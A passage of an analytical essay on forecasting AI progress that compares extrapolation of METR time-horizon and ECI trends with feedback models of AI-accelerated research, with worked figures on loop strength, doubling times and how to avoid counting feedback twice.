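Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model rules out a software-only singularity. If only compute for experiments limits algorithmic progress, better AI cannot speed that progress up, and the feedback strength is zero. Their estimate that algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year is imprecise, with a confidence interval from about 1.9-fold to 37-fold.

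The forecast started from a doubling time of seven months. Extrapolating the rates METR has since measured for 2023 onwards gives a one-month horizon in 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins. Under the equation, the horizon can grow faster only if compute does, but METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the recent acceleration at Anthropic. So the equation probably omits something, such as help from AI or unusually large gains from reinforcement learning, or else the change in METR's tasks made the trend look steeper than it was.

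### Few assumptions or many

A trend's main advantage is that it includes every influence on past progress, even those nobody has identified. If AI was already speeding up research while METR collected its data, the slope reflects this. Extending the line also doesn't require knowing the elasticity of substitution between chips and researchers.

A forecaster extrapolating a single trend still has to choose a curve. METR compared three shapes for models released between 2019 and March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR also rejects the logistic curve, which starts like an exponential and later levels off, because growth has shown no sign of slowing. Until growth slows, tiny differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. Early data are equally weak evidence about an acceleration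 that has barely begun, so the exponential's good fit up to 2025 doesn't establish which curve to use for 2030.

A trend also doesn't show when its causes are about to change. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* notes that limits on compute would slow the growth of the horizon, while automated AI research would speed it up. The paper expects substantial automation once the horizon reaches tens of hours, which would shorten the time left until the horizon reaches one month. The measured horizon is now close to tens of hours, so forecasters want to extend the trend over a range where the paper that introduced it did not expect it to hold unchanged.

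A feedback model can estimate the effect of either change, and of scenarios with no precedent in the data, such as a company automating all its research while its stock of chips stays fixed. But its forecasts depend on uncertain inputs, which so far allow loop strengths from below 0.2 to above 1, and an error in the model's structure can shift a forecast by years.

### Why the curves separate late

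If the loop is only slightly stronger than it needs to be, acceleration remains hidden for a long time. Take the case where k, the exponent that sets how much the growth rate rises with A, is 0.1. Each doubling then takes 93 percent as long as the one before, and three doublings take

1 + 0.93 + 0.87 = 2.8

initial doubling times, compared with 3 at a steady rate. If A triples every year at first, the difference is about a month and a half in almost two years. With k at −0.1, where progress is slowing down, three doublings take 3.2 initial doubling times, so even opposite futures are only three months apart.

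The next table compares the accelerating case with steady growth at the same moment. It uses about 4.5 ECI points per doubling of A and excludes growth in training compute.

| Years since the start | Doublings at a steady rate | Doublings with k at 0.1 | Lead in ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 3 | 3.2 | 1 |
| 3.2 | 5 | 5.9 | 4 |
| 6.3 | 10 | 16 | 27 |

After almost two years, the lead is one ECI point, the same as the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, so a single good release could produce or hide it. A lead is even harder to detect on METR's measure, because the confidence interval for one model often extends a factor of two in each direction.

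A much stronger loop would be detectable sooner. With k at 0.5, three doublings take only 2.2 initial doubling times. A trend that stays straight for two or three years is therefore good evidence against a very strong loop over that period, but not against a weak one. Burtsev reaches the same conclusion from the delay in his equations.

### The record so far

Horizons on METR's measure have grown faster than the long-run trend predicted. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* includes a naive extrapolation from o1, an OpenAI model released in December 2024 with a horizon of 39 minutes. If horizons doubled every 218 days, they would reach one month 4.8 years after o1. The same extrapolation predicts a horizon of about two and a half hours for February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours that month, although METR had changed some of its tasks by then.

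Choosing a faster trend did not fully correct the underestimate. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a forecast from early 2026, when the longest time horizon was about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. The forecaster raised this figure to 24 hours because growth might have sped up, but soon considered even that too low.

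By contrast, *AI 2027*, which assumed strong feedback, overestimated the pace of progress. The AI Futures Project first estimated that actual progress was about 65 percent as fast as its scenario predicted, and later about 75 percent. At 75 percent, a year of events in the scenario takes 16 months in reality. Progress in the scenario speeds up over time, so the rise from 65 to 75 percent suggests that real progress has sped up too.

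ECI has stayed roughly on its post-2024 trend. This seems to conflict with METR's finding that Anthropic's models have been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, partly because the two results cover different models. METR's higher figure includes models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi sees a case that public models alone show a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no other change of pace.

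Growing release delays could hide an acceleration from outsiders. Suppose a laboratory's internal models gain 20 ECI points a year, but the time between finishing a model and releasing it rises from two months to five over the year. The public models then reflect only nine months of internal progress that year, so they gain 15 points.

Estimates of Anthropic's acceleration rose quickly during the autumn of 2026. In September the company reported that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration caused by AI, and its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The estimate was 1.7 in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 1.9 in METR's November report. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

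METR's comparison also depends on its starting date. It measures the recent pace against the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and Infobae reports METR's warning that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, part of the acceleration is a return to a normal rate. Allowing for such doubts, METR estimates the true speed-up at a factor of 1.3 to 3. It also warns that Anthropic's index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and may overstate the real improvement.

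Naam argues this last point further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* by comparing the forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in those companies' own work. At an 80 percent success rate, the time horizon for real tasks inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend implied, and the gap is widening. Naam uses little data from Anthropic because it has not published comparable detail.

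Naam's data cover only four months, a short period for measuring a growth rate, and staff may give AI harder work as it improves, which would hide some of the gain. But the data have a clear advantage for a feedback model because they come from work a laboratory needs done. A better AI speeds up its successor by doing that work, and performance on self-contained test problems is only a rough guide to how well it does so.

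METR's latest measurements also show that models do better on tasks whose results can be checked than on work that requires judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the time-horizon results on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, which requires judgement, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

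Commentators can therefore use *AI 2027* to support opposite conclusions. According to thezvi, the pace of AI research doubled several months earlier than in the scenario, while Naam says AI's performance on real work is falling further behind it. Both can be right, since the first claim is about the speed of progress on an index and the second is about the length of tasks AI can complete in a company. Together they would suggest that the narrow abilities a laboratory measures are accelerating faster than its ability to automate whole research projects, a difference that a single trend line cannot show.

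### Choosing a method and combining the two

For a milestone a few doublings away, the choice of doubling time matters more than feedback. Suppose the horizon starts at 12 hours with a doubling time of 131 days, and feedback makes each doubling take 10 percent less time than the last. The horizon reaches one month after about 430 days, compared with 498 on the steady trend. This difference of about 68 days is much smaller than the 410 days between the fastest and slowest trends in the first table, so a trend with a range of doubling times is the better tool here.

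The same acceleration cuts the time to reach a working year of 2,000 hours, which is 7.4 doublings away, from 967 days to about 710. At this distance, acceleration matters about as much as the doubling time did for the shorter milestone, and the supply of chips has more time to change. A forecaster looking that far ahead, or judging a policy that restricts chips, needs a causal model.

The two methods work best together when the forecaster takes the starting pace from the trend and uses the model only to estimate how that pace will change. The main danger is counting feedback twice. If AI already made research 1.5 times as fast during the years that produced the trend, and a forecaster expects this to rise to 2, the pace should go up by a factor of 2/1.5, or about 1.33. Multiplying the trend by 2 would count the existing 1.5-fold speedup again.

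The same correction works with loop strength. When loop strength is below one, feedback eventually multiplies growth from outside inputs by 1/(1 − loop strength). Suppose ECI rises by 15 points a year and loop strength has been steady at 0.4. Outside inputs then account for 15 × 0.6, or 9 points, and feedback for the other 6. The table shows the pace at which progress would settle if outside inputs or loop strength changed.

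| Growth of outside inputs | Loop strength stays at 0.4 | Rises to 0.6 | Rises to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues as before | 15 points a year | 22.5 | 45 |
| Halves | 7.5 | 11 | 22.5 |
| Stops | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the growth of inputs halves while the loop strength rises to 0.6, progress slows to 11 points a year, even though AI helps with research more than before. If the loop strength rises to 0.8 instead, progress is 50% faster than the old trend. Someone who saw only the ECI curve could mistake the first case for a weakening loop.

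These are long-run rates, and efficiency can take years to adjust, so a forecast for the next 12 months should stay closer to the existing 15 points. METR found no evidence of serious limits on Anthropic's algorithms, compute or data over the next year, though it has little confidence in that conclusion. This finding supports giving the trend most of the weight for 2027 and the feedback model more weight each year after that. If the loop strength exceeded one, the formula would no longer apply, because growth would not settle at a steady rate. The forecaster would then have to simulate the rounds one by one, starting from the trend's current pace and setting a minimum length for each round.
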